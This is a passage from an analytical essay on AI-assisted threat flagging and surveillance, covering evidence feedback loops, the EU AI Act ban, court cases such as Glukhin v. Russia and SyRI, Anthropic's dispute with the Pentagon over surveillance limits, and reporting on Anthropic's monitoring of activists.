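Counting the same evidence repeatedly can greatly inflate the estimated probability that someone is a threat. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a real threat, and that a summary like this is ten times as likely for a threat as for anyone else. Reading it once should raise the probability from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. If officers treat a second summary of the same evidence as independent, they will put the probability at about 9 per cent, and a third will raise it to about 50 per cent, even though the woman has done nothing new. The patrol loop required an officer to see another offence, but this loop can run entirely on text the system generated.

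Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. It is uncertain how strongly it would affect security officers reading these summaries, but the workloads are a reason for concern. The Chinese religious affairs unit, which once had many teams of analysts, was down to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. If one person reviewed even 2,000 a month, they would have about five minutes for each. In Bristol, a worker checking a much shorter list of children at risk gave up because the checking took too long.

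The format of a summary can add to the problem. The religious affairs unit's templates had a section for each target's scandals and another for "grab handles", or weaknesses officials could exploit. A model told to fill in every section will tend to find something to put there, and a reviewer may take a complete form as a sign of a thorough investigation. Asking the model to check its own work offers limited protection. In a Chinese operation to recruit informants in Syria, the operator had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and review messages that Claude had drafted. A model can catch different mistakes under different prompts, but it is likely to miss many of the same ones in both roles.

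People can pass an unsupported claim along in the same way, as the plaintiffs in the Catch and Revoke case alleged. The officials who received those letters could have checked the underlying reports, just as an officer can read the woman's original post about her landlord. A language model makes skipping that step more tempting because it can supply a polished summary for every file.

An agency could measure the problem without releasing anyone. It could insert false statements into a random sample of summaries, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before anyone acts on them. It could also give some reviewers only the original records and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw a summary. To stop the repetition, it would have to label everything a model had written and exclude that text when the model next assessed the same person. The label would need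 to stay on after an officer approved the text, since approval after five minutes' reading adds very little evidence.

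## What has stopped or corrected flagging systems

An agency could correct its records for feedback or label text that a model wrote, but only if it wanted to find its own mistakes. Police who have dropped or changed a flagging system have usually done so under outside pressure.

### What the EU ban covers

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to judge things such as a person's behaviour, reliability or movements. The Act's preamble lists nationality, address, debts and number of children among the characteristics that cannot support such a prediction by themselves. In Xinjiang, by comparison, breaking the birth-control rules was the most common reason for internment recorded on the Karakax List.

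The word "solely" leaves police a lot of room. They may use AI to help a human assess whether a suspect was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places. A force might argue that a decision no longer rests solely on profiling once an officer has reviewed the score, but that argument would be weak if the officer had five minutes for each case.

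The Act's definition of AI narrows the ban further, because it excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Pasco's points table would probably fall outside it, and so might much of Xinjiang's police platform. The ban also concerns criminal offences, so it would not clearly stop an agency from predicting that a farmer will take a lawful petition to the capital.

The Act's largest gap on dissent is national security. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A police force that used one tool on both burglars and extremists could not claim that exemption, but a domestic intelligence service might. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) describes a similar pattern in Britain, where the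 government exempts intelligence agencies from many of the rules it does make.

National authorities enforce the EU ban, and since August 2025 they have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, including the police. There seems to be no widely reported case of a regulator penalising a police force under the ban by late 2026. This may be because forces are obeying it or because nobody has checked.

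A law like this would not constrain a ruler who controls both the legislature and the regulator. Even in the EU, the agencies most likely to look for dissent are the ones that can most easily claim an exemption.

### City bans in the United States

Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020. Its police were early users of the PredPol software, but their chief had suspended it in 2017. Oakland, which had considered PredPol and decided against it, passed its own ban in January 2021. Both bans did more to prevent police from adopting or reviving such software than to end its use.

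From 2012, the data company Palantir ran a program in New Orleans that used social ties and police records to identify people likely to be involved in shootings. Members of the city council did not know about it until the technology site The Verge revealed it in February 2018. The mayor let the agreement lapse within weeks, and the council banned predictive policing in December 2020.

A council that bans or limits a surveillance tool needs access to contracts and records for years afterwards to check whether police obey. In 2022 New Orleans relaxed its ban on facial recognition but kept limits on its use. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that, despite those limits, officers had received live alerts from a private network of facial-recognition cameras for about two years.

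City bans also apply only within the city and do not bind federal agencies such as the State Department, whose review of student visa holders involved people in many cities. They depend on councillors whom voters can replace and the police chief cannot arrest, so this check has no obvious counterpart in a state like China.

### Glukhin v. Russia

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin, the lone protester whom Moscow police traced through the metro, carried a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist on a train. Police found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel. They arrested him a week later, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to give notice of a demonstration using an object that could be quickly assembled.

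In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to free expression and private life. He could not prove that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him. The judges accepted his account because the authorities had offered no other explanation for how they had identified him so quickly. If courts insisted on direct proof, an agency could defeat a challenge to a secret flag by keeping no records.

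The judges then asked whether the intrusion had been necessary. Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and the data revealed his political opinions. They considered live facial recognition especially intrusive and found that using it against him was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. A more accurate camera would not have changed this reasoning, which concerned what police may do with a correct match.

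The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, but it had little power to make Russia pay. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The judges could still hear the case because the events happened before Russia left the Convention. By the time they ruled, Russian law barred officials from carrying out judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022. A protester in a similar position could still rely on the ruling as a precedent in the 46 states still bound by the Convention.

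### Pasco County and the Dutch welfare model

In March 2021, six months after the Tampa Bay Times published its investigation, four people whom deputies had targeted or whose children were on the list sued the Pasco sheriff in federal court. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, represented them. The sheriff's office said in 2023 that it had ended the programme. In a December 2024 settlement, it admitted violating the plaintiffs' constitutional rights, paid them $105,000 and promised not to restart the programme.

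The lawsuit helped end the list, though no judge ordered it closed. Its effect is hard to separate from the newspaper's because of the order of events. The plaintiffs could hardly have sued so effectively without the manuals and video that reporters had obtained, but three years of bad publicity had not produced an admission.

In February 2020 a district court in The Hague ended the Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) programme by striking down the law behind it. SyRI linked data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check whether the model was reliable or discriminated against poor neighbourhoods. They ruled that the law did not fairly balance fighting fraud against protecting private life, and the government did not appeal.

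Both cases needed people who knew about the system, lawyers willing to sue, and officials who expected to obey the judges. Courts in authoritarian states sometimes rule against local officials, but the ruling may achieve nothing, as the Yang family found after winning their land case in Jiangsu.

### How long errors stayed hidden

People can challenge a flagging system in court only after somebody finds out about it. Barez, Friend and colleagues argue in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that harms from security programmes stay invisible until a whistleblower or litigant forces disclosure. In some of the best-documented cases, disclosure took a long time.

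| System | Who exposed it | Problem dates from | Made public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang detention orders | Leaker and journalists | June 2017 | November 2019 | 2.4 years |
| Chicago's outdated scores | Inspector general | August 2016 | January 2020 | 3.4 years |
| Pasco's list | Newspaper | 2015 or earlier | September 2020 | 5 years or more |
| Plainfield's failed predictions | Non-profit newsroom | February 2018 | October 2023 | 5.6 years |
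| New Orleans' secret programme | Technology news site | 2012 | February 2018 | About 6 years |

The leak was the fastest method, surprisingly, since it happened under the most secretive of the five governments. But five cases are too few to rank the methods. The sample is also biased because nobody can measure the delay for a system whose errors are still hidden, so typical delays are probably longer than these. The inspector general had the clear advantage of access to the department's own database. An outsider could not have checked what commanders believed about the people on the list.

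Official inspectors do not always have that access. According to Barez and colleagues, British and French surveillance laws have barred oversight bodies from inspecting raw data sets. Privacy International had to use leaked documents, vague procurement requests and public statements to piece together how intelligence agencies use AI.

Exposure also had different consequences in each place. New Orleans ended its programme within weeks, while Pasco's lasted another three years. Chicago closed its list before the inspector general published a report on it. In Xinjiang, officials reportedly destroyed documents and tightened control over information after the leaks. Most of the pressure came from abroad, where the leaked documents added to the case for sanctions and for the 2021 US law against importing goods made with Uyghur forced labour.

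Leaks are therefore the only check discussed here that clearly works on an agency answerable only to a ruler, but they work by informing people outside the country and can be very dangerous for whoever copies the files. A ruler could in principle appoint an honest inspector out of self-interest, to find out whether local officials were inventing threats. That inspector might correct the mistaken flags that hurt the ruler but not those that hurt only the people detained.

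### Anthropic and the Defense Department

By refusing to sell or by attaching conditions, a supplier may be able to limit surveillance before anyone is flagged. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

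The company's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that mass domestic surveillance was legal only to the extent that the law had not caught up with AI. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of anyone's life, at massive scale. Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so its condition would not have protected critics living abroad.

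The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's control over how the department used the software. A senior official told reporters that the two exceptions had a large grey area around them and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

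The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If the government can lawfully buy people's location records and have a model search them for protesters, then "any lawful use" would allow that, whatever Parnell thought the phrase covered. Congress had not closed the gap Amodei described, so without the contract term nothing would have limited that practice. The department still had a fair point that elected legislators should set such limits.

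On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk". Amodei had said this label was reserved for US adversaries and had never been applied to an American company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the department's reasons from the court's opinion. A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to alter the model, and an occasion when an executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael thought this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

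Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The appeals court's majority read the law as covering any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's speech about AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and sabotage, not at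 a contractor that openly enforces its own conditions.

The label was still in force in November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and 17 former US officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

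### Whether limits cost security or only move demand

The government's supporters say that limits like Anthropic's endanger soldiers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a reasonable worry about any software that an army relies on in combat, but there is little evidence of actual harm. Michael's memo concerned what Anthropic might do in the future, and Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

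How much ordinary policing loses by giving up prediction depends on the tool. Chicago probably lost little by closing its list, since RAND found no sign that the list had prevented shootings. A city that bans place-based software could lose the modest fall in serious crime that Jabri measured, unless officers choose similar places themselves. The Los Angeles trial suggests that police analysts might choose them nearly as well as the software does.

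There is better evidence that buyers turn to other suppliers. Constantin reports, citing the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that by September 2026 the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI workload off Anthropic and expected to move the rest that month. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reported in August that two more companies' models had joined Google's on the department's general AI portal. Six months after the designation, dealing with Anthropic's refusal had taken the department time and effort, but it still had several other suppliers.

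The replacements may have come with limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes added contract language that bars the department from intentionally using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company says this includes buying commercially available personal data, which was Amodei's example, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Anthropic's refusal, or the publicity around it, may therefore have helped lead a competitor to adopt a version of the limit.

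That version may be weak. The word "intentionally" might permit incidental surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI's wording ties the limit to existing law, which Amodei considered inadequate. A supplier also has to know how customers use its product, which is difficult on a classified network. Enforcing a limit has also become riskier. Constantin describes a June 2026 presidential memo that requires vendors to get government approval before disabling or modifying a model the military depends on. Henderson warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

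Suppliers have even less influence over a ruler who owns them or can do without them. A state-owned military contractor built Xinjiang's platform and could hardly have refused. Foreign companies can refuse, and Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But banning the consultant behind Mali's Lakana 360 did not stop that system, which could already use local models. Refusal probably works best where a product is hard to replace, and free models keep reducing the number of such products.

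### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

A supplier that limits state surveillance can also monitor its own critics. *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026), an investigation published in The American Prospect in September 2026, is based on job advertisements and interviews with Anthropic's security staff. One advertisement was for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". On a podcast, a security manager said the goal was to move from reacting to incidents to "predictive and preventative" work.

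Some of what Boguslaw reports looks like ordinary protection for executives. Samdesk, a monitoring company, warned Anthropic about an hour in advance that organisers had brought forward a protest near an executive's meetings, and staff arranged another route to the hotel. Anthropic also reported a man to San Francisco police for telling Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he was joking. Most companies would report such a message, but Anthropic, citing its internal policy, refused to show police the messages. This made it harder for them to judge whether he was serious.

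The tracking of "persons of interest" is closer to predictive flagging. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it follows concerning behaviour over time to catch escalation early, and the newspaper reported that security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents that the company later reported to police. The share of flags that were right can't be calculated from this without knowing how many people the company was tracking. If five of them were later involved in incidents, the share would be a quarter if the company was tracking 20 people, but one in 400 if it was tracking 2,000.

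Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The article does not show that the company tracks peaceful critics as individuals, and Boguslaw's description of a plan to "surveil dissent" goes further than the documents he quotes. Listing activism beside terrorism in a job advertisement is still concerning, because it gives analysts little guidance on how to tell protest from a threat.

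Companies also have reasons to report too many people. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* said that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to "over-disclose", even though they know police should not be targeting some of the people they name. If Anthropic's security staff wrongly listed someone, that person would have a harder time finding out than Matthew Lott's family did. Reporters obtained the sheriff's manual and visit logs under Florida's public records law, but such laws generally do not cover a private company's files.
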